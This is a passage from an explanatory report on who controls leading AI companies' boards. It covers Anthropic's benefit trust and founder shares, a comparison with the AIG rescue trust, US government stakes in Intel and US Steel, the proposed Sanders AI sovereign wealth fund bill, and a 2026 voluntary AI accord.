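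The listing makes the founders even more important. According to thezvi, their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares can together overrule the trust. If so, the founders would need employees' support to change the trust, but not outside investors' support.

The employees' votes resemble a formal version of the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders against the trustees instead of threatening to leave. An important difference, thezvi reports, is that the number of Class E votes an employee receives depends almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. Employees who would personally gain most from a higher share price therefore have less say than those who have given much of that gain away, though both groups may be loyal to the company's leaders.

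The best argument for the founders' share is that it protects the company's purpose from investors. A 2024 *Time* article raised the concern that Amazon and Google, which had put billions into Anthropic, might press it to cut corners. Both companies now hold stock without votes, and no investor can win a general vote if the founders vote together. The founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, and their filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A trustee concerned with safety might well prefer them to the average shareholder.

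But the trust was supposed to check the company's leaders as well as its investors. If the founders decided the trustees were too cautious, the people the trust was overseeing would hold most of the votes needed to weaken it.

The founders' share has no fixed end date. It ends, along with the employees' special votes, after most of the founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups elected in turn for three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer trying to replace directors. If the Class T stock passed to someone who did not share the trust's purpose, the company's rules would still hold directors to the public benefit provisions. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but doubts that this will happen before AI has become far more powerful than people. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the trust's power should grow as the technology became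 more dangerous. If thezvi is right about the timing, the founders will still be in charge when the most dangerous decisions have to be made.

### Has the trust changed a decision?

The trust's clearest effect so far is on who sits on the board. Without it, shareholders would have filled the seats that the trust filled, and they might have chosen other people. Whether the trust has changed what Anthropic does is harder to show.

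The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models, in 2026. The trust was created for decisions of this kind, and when Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trustees' role included advising the board and managers on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI. But the trustees could only advise, and the managers might have limited the release anyway. Kolter's evidence that OpenAI's committee had twice formally asked for a delay is stronger, because he testified to it in court and the committee had the power to insist.

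The trust has no veto, its members depend on the company for information, the founders can probably overrule it with their employees' help, and nobody has seen it win an argument. Some critics infer that it may be powerless. One reply is that a power to remove directors can work without being used. The threat of Treasury directors seems to have worked that way at the rescued American banks, and Anthropic's directors might similarly take the trustees' concerns seriously because they want to keep their seats. Outsiders would have difficulty telling whether this was happening or the trustees simply never objected to anything.

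Unlike the bank programme, though, Anthropic's arrangement has no known trigger. The company has not announced any event that would automatically lead the trustees to replace a director, such as the release of a model against the safety committee's advice, so a director cannot know what the trustees would tolerate.

The share sale could make such conflicts more frequent. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Putting public benefit first could become very costly. thezvi estimates that Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power, and many of the bills will come due whether or not it has released a model that quarter. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. But it had about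 $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to delay a release for some time if its board chose to.

Anthropic has warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of their shares, and that it might delay or give up opportunities. The warning also helps Anthropic legally, because people who buy shares after reading it could not easily claim, as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders did, that the company had taken them by surprise. However, thezvi thought the filing played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, in an effort to sound like a normal business.

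Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cited Elon Musk's offer for Twitter as an example. It was so high that the directors could not properly have refused it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board could refuse such an offer even without a trust. Head Topics reports that Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

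### The two trusts side by side

| | AIG Credit Facility Trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The US Treasury, with the money going to the government's general fund | None; the trust has a purpose instead |
| Stated aim | Decisions "in or not opposed to" the Treasury's best interests; the highest value when selling the stock | A responsible balance between shareholders, the people the company affects and its public benefit |
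| Economic interest | Dividends and sale proceeds from nearly 80 percent of AIG's equity, all for the government | None |
| Appointment of trustees | The New York Fed chose all of them | The company chose the first five, and trustees elect their successors |
| Removal of trustees | By the other two trustees, or by the New York Fed for serious failings | One-year terms, after which the other trustees can replace them |
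| Liability | None for reasonable decisions made in good faith; the trust also covered legal costs | Morley and colleagues give no standard |
| Enforcement | The New York Fed, as a party to the agreement | The company, and shareholders with a large enough stake held for long enough |
| End date | No fixed date; closed in January 2011 after AIG repaid its loan | None announced |

Trustees elect directors under both arrangements, but only AIG's were told to maximise the value of their stock, and the agreement made this binding only when they sold it. Anthropic's trustees could not follow such an instruction, because their share pays nothing and they cannot sell it. They can therefore accept a fall in the company's value without breaking a promise to anyone who expects a return from the trust. They also have no measure of success as clear as the repayment of AIG's loan, so they have to judge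 for themselves whether the company balances its aims responsibly.

AIG's trustees were more accountable to an outside body, the New York Fed, which had appointed them and which answered to Congress through the Federal Reserve Board. Anthropic's trustees answer mainly to one another, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do.

In the hypothetical vote on delaying a dangerous model, Anthropic's directors could properly vote either way, as at any public benefit corporation, but most of them would have been chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company. If the board released the model, the trustees could not stop the release, unlike OpenAI's committee, but they could replace some of the directors before the next vote.

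## What do recent government stakes and bills say about seats on AI companies' boards?

The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In the two best-known deals, with the chipmaker Intel and with US Steel, the government obtained the right to choose just one director. No government is known to have rescued an AI developer, so there is no direct evidence of how government-appointed directors would behave on an AI developer's board. The nearest evidence is the terms the US government sought at other companies, and a Senate bill that would put public representatives on the boards of America's large AI companies.

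### What Washington took from Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that Intel would give the government a tenth of the company. He said he had suggested the idea to Tan, who agreed. According to IANS (2026), the government invested $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received.

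The government's stake of a tenth of Intel gave it no board seat and no special right to information. The government also agreed to vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions, so it is less free than an ordinary shareholder to vote against a director. At GM, by contrast, the Treasury kept its right to vote on who became a director.

The US Steel deal gave the government more power, though the government invested nothing. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, bought US Steel in June 2025, and the government approved the purchase on condition that the government receive a "golden share". The share lets the government appoint one independent director. US Steel also needs the government's consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. Trump or someone he designates holds the right of consent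 while he is president, after which it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after officials said they would use the golden share to block it. The government could do this without a director because the share gave it a power of consent. Nippon Steel owned all of US Steel's ordinary shares, so there were no minority shareholders to complain that the company was keeping work at the plant for political reasons.

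A government that wanted to delay dangerous AI models would likewise find a veto over releases more useful than a single board seat. But a director who was allowed to report back to the government could tell it when to use the veto.

The US government also tried to rescue Spirit Airlines in 2026. The attempt resembled the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 more than the Intel investment did, but it failed and put nobody on the airline's board.

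The government can influence a board without owning any shares. In November 2026 Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged corporate misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the board took him back less than two weeks later, allegedly after the White House lobbied intensely for his return. Trump said he "felt very strongly about it". A government that wants a particular person to run a company may not welcome directors who question that person's conduct, including on safety.

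Trump then said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. He had earlier worried that owning shares could expose the government to accusations of insider trading. A board seat would increase that risk.

### The 2026 proposals for stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump told reporters that he would soon meet with AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Asked later about taking such stakes, he said "I might". The Pentagon's technology chief opposed the idea.

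OpenAI made the most specific offer, reportedly a 5% stake for the US government (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, July 2, 2026). Sam Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, which he presented as a way to share AI's profits with the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised other possible motives, such as friendship with Trump and government contracts. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

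No public account of these ideas included board seats. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation, but it would not have let the government elect any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. The government would have had to negotiate a board seat separately.

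Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Japan's government had a similar reason to want TEPCO's reactors running. A small stake without directors would give Washington that incentive but no new power to slow the company down.

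In China, a tiny stake can come with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. The investor got the seat through an agreement, since 1 percent of the votes was too few to win it. China's government also invests in many AI start-ups, often in return for a say in some of their decisions.

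### How the Sanders bill would fill board seats

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. He and Trump both want the public to own part of the AI industry, a pairing that Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, called unusual. But Trump discussed voluntary stakes, while Sanders would make the companies hand over half their stock.

The bill covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 to give the government half, because creating only 50 would give it a third. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the government an equal number. A company that paid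 too little would owe 60 percent, which would give the government a majority.

The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners. Under the U.S. Senate text that Sanders posted, the President would choose each commissioner from a list drawn up by a congressional leader, and the Senate would have to confirm the choice.

| Commissioner | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
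| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of labour | Senate majority leader |
| Manager of a pension fund, endowment or similar fund | Speaker of the House |
| Person experienced in developing, deploying or governing AI | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

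No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms. They could not own stakes in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving office. The President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

None of the seven commissioners would have to be an expert in AI safety. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes one commissioner as representing "AI safety expertise", but under the bill's text that seat could go to someone who had spent a career selling AI products. The commissioner for public safety could be a national-security specialist who wanted American models released before Chinese ones.

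The commissioners could not sit on the companies' boards, but they would choose the fund's representatives and use its votes to elect as many of them as possible.

Two weeks before introducing the bill, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, also understood the government's representation to be proportional to its stake. But the bill could give the government more than half the seats, because under Delaware's default rule the candidates with the most votes win. A fund with half the votes would tie only if all the other shareholders voted for the same rival candidates. At a company with thousands of shareholders, some of whom never vote, the fund could usually fill every seat.

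The bill would require companies to give the government half of every class of stock, whatever their charters provided. Read literally, the bill covers OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T shares. The government would hold half the votes in both classes, so neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust could choose directors over its objection. This would weaken both arrangements, which were meant to keep shareholders from having the final say.

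Another section, meant to separate AI businesses from the rest of large technology companies, would bar an AI company from sharing a director or officer with any organisation that is not an AI company. The rule would probably end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its foundation. It would also force Vas Narasimhan to choose between running Novartis and sitting on Anthropic's board. The government's representatives could not be directors of a hospital or a drugmaker, which would rule out many people who know how other industries test dangerous products.

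### The representatives' duty and immunity

The bill would require the representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition between AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Pursuing these goals would be a "proper purpose" even when it conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders. This would override Delaware law, the company's charter and a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests.

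Like the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Sanders representatives would owe no duties to shareholders, but they would have their own duty to the public, whereas those directors answer to the conservator. In the hypothetical vote on delaying a dangerous model, the representatives could vote to wait simply because it was safer for the public, without needing a business reason or fearing a shareholder lawsuit. They would hold about half of the nine seats instead of two, so they would need at most one other director's support.

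However, the bill does not rank the five goals. A representative who expected a delay to cause job losses or push a company towards insolvency could vote to release the model and cite worker welfare or solvency. The bill would also let the government's representatives at OpenAI set aside the company's stricter mission-only rule, so they could have more freedom to compromise on safety than the other directors.

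The bill gives nobody a right to sue a representative who neglects public safety. The commissioners could use their votes to replace that representative, but they would first have to know what had happened in the boardroom. The bill does not settle whether representatives may pass on confidential information.

The public would learn even less, partly because of an apparent drafting mistake. The commission would have to publish how it voted its shares every quarter. It would also have to report annually on the positions taken by each commissioner on an AI company's board, but another clause bars commissioners from those boards. The annual report would therefore cover no commissioners, and it would omit the representatives who did attend board meetings.

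The scope of the protection from lawsuits is also unclear. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, thinks it covers other directors who vote with the representatives. The text protects representatives and actions of a board, but does not mention other directors. Only representatives receive the new duty, so other directors would still owe the ordinary duties to shareholders.

Suppose four government representatives and one independent director vote for a delay that the independent director knows will lose shareholders money. Shareholders could not ask a judge to reverse the delay, but they might still sue the independent director for damages, arguing that bad faith is separate from the board's action. The director would reply that suing over a vote challenges the board's action. A judge could accept either argument, so a cautious lawyer would tell the director to give a business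 reason for the vote. The uncertainty matters most where the government has fewer than half the seats, because its representatives would then need the votes of colleagues willing to risk paying damages.

### Objections and replies

Critics mainly fear political control. The American Action Forum expects non-government directors to change their positions for fear of retaliation. It also predicts that AI companies would use the government's seats to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and that suppliers would try to please the White House instead of making the best product. The magazine Reason called the transfer of shares a seizure of property.

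Sanders told reporters that the commissioners' decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". Supporters can also point to the limit on party membership, the lists from Congress and the restrictions on the President's power to dismiss commissioners.

That last safeguard may not survive, because the Supreme Court struck down similar protection from removal for FHFA's director in *Collins*, and a president could ask it to do the same for the commissioners. If the Court agreed, the president could control half the votes at every large American AI company. The president could then order a careful testing programme, but could also order companies to release models faster or to dismiss a chief executive who had criticised the administration.

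The 2008 rescues only partly support the critics, since politicians mostly bypassed the directors the Treasury had chosen. But those directors had no orders to pursue public goals, and the new representatives would have such orders. Representatives with a published duty might make political pressure easier to see, but only if somebody reported what they did.

The American Action Forum also objects that representatives with the same five goals would vote the same way at every company, which would damage competition. The bill forbids the commission to use its voting rights to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. It points to the Clayton Act, which generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. The commission could comply by sending different people to each board, but they would still have the same employer and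 goals.

A common agenda could improve safety. A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to wait. Representatives on every board could ask all the companies to complete the same tests before release. But the ban on coordination might prevent this, because companies compete partly on when they release models. The clause restricts how the commission uses its shares, so the representatives might still be free to reach the same position on their own. Congress could remove the doubt by adding an exception for safety testing, or by making the tests compulsory for every company, which would not require directors.

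The critics' other main objection is that government directors would slow innovation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants that to some extent. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, he argued that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". He believes that companies built AI from the work of millions of people without paying them, so the public has a right to both the profits and the decisions.

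The objection is stronger when applied to new investment. A company that sold investors $10 billion of new shares would have to give the fund an equal number of shares for free, so investors would probably offer about half as much for each share. That would be hard for OpenAI, which depends on new investment. Representatives who favoured a delay might then have to choose between safety and keeping the company alive. The bill forbids using the fund's money to save a failing AI company, so a rescue would need money from somewhere else.

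The fund would also give voters a reason to care about share prices. Sanders estimated its value at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American about $1,000 a year. He told reporters that the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. A representative who voted to delay a model could therefore reduce millions of people's payments. The Treasury faced a milder form of this pressure at GM, where it wanted a good price for its shares but hardly anyone expected a cheque from the sale.

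The companies or their shareholders might also argue in court that the transfer of stock is unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a court cancelled the transfer, the representatives would lose the votes that had elected them.

### The bill's prospects after November 2026

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and showed no Senate action after its referral to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

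Democrats won both the Senate and the House from Republicans on November 3, according to Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*, and will take over in January 2027. Sanders's bill will expire with the old Congress, so he would have to reintroduce it. Friendlier committee chairs could give it a hearing, which it did not get in 2026.

But the bill is still very unlikely to become law before 2029. Trump promised on election night to veto Democratic legislation, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He likes the idea of public stakes, but the ones he has discussed are voluntary, and he has not proposed giving power over the companies' boards to commissioners he could not freely dismiss.

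Congress might send even a sympathetic president only part of the bill. Senators can usually block legislation unless 60 of them vote to proceed, but a special procedure for taxes and spending needs only a simple majority. The stock tax might qualify, though the clauses on directors' duties and immunity probably would not, because the procedure excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. The government could then end up owning half of each company, with directors who owed their duties to all its shareholders, much as at GM.

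### A board committee without public directors

The White House took a different route on September 29, 2026, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

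The accord leaves the companies' existing directors in place, so the government does not need to buy shares or change anyone's legal duties. A committee that regularly hears from an outside auditor would also have filled one of the gaps at GM. But OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's board already had safety committees, so the promise of such a committee changed little at the two companies with the most unusual boards.

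The committee could matter more if a company were later sued, because the auditor's warnings would be evidence in any claim that directors had breached their oversight duty. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise.
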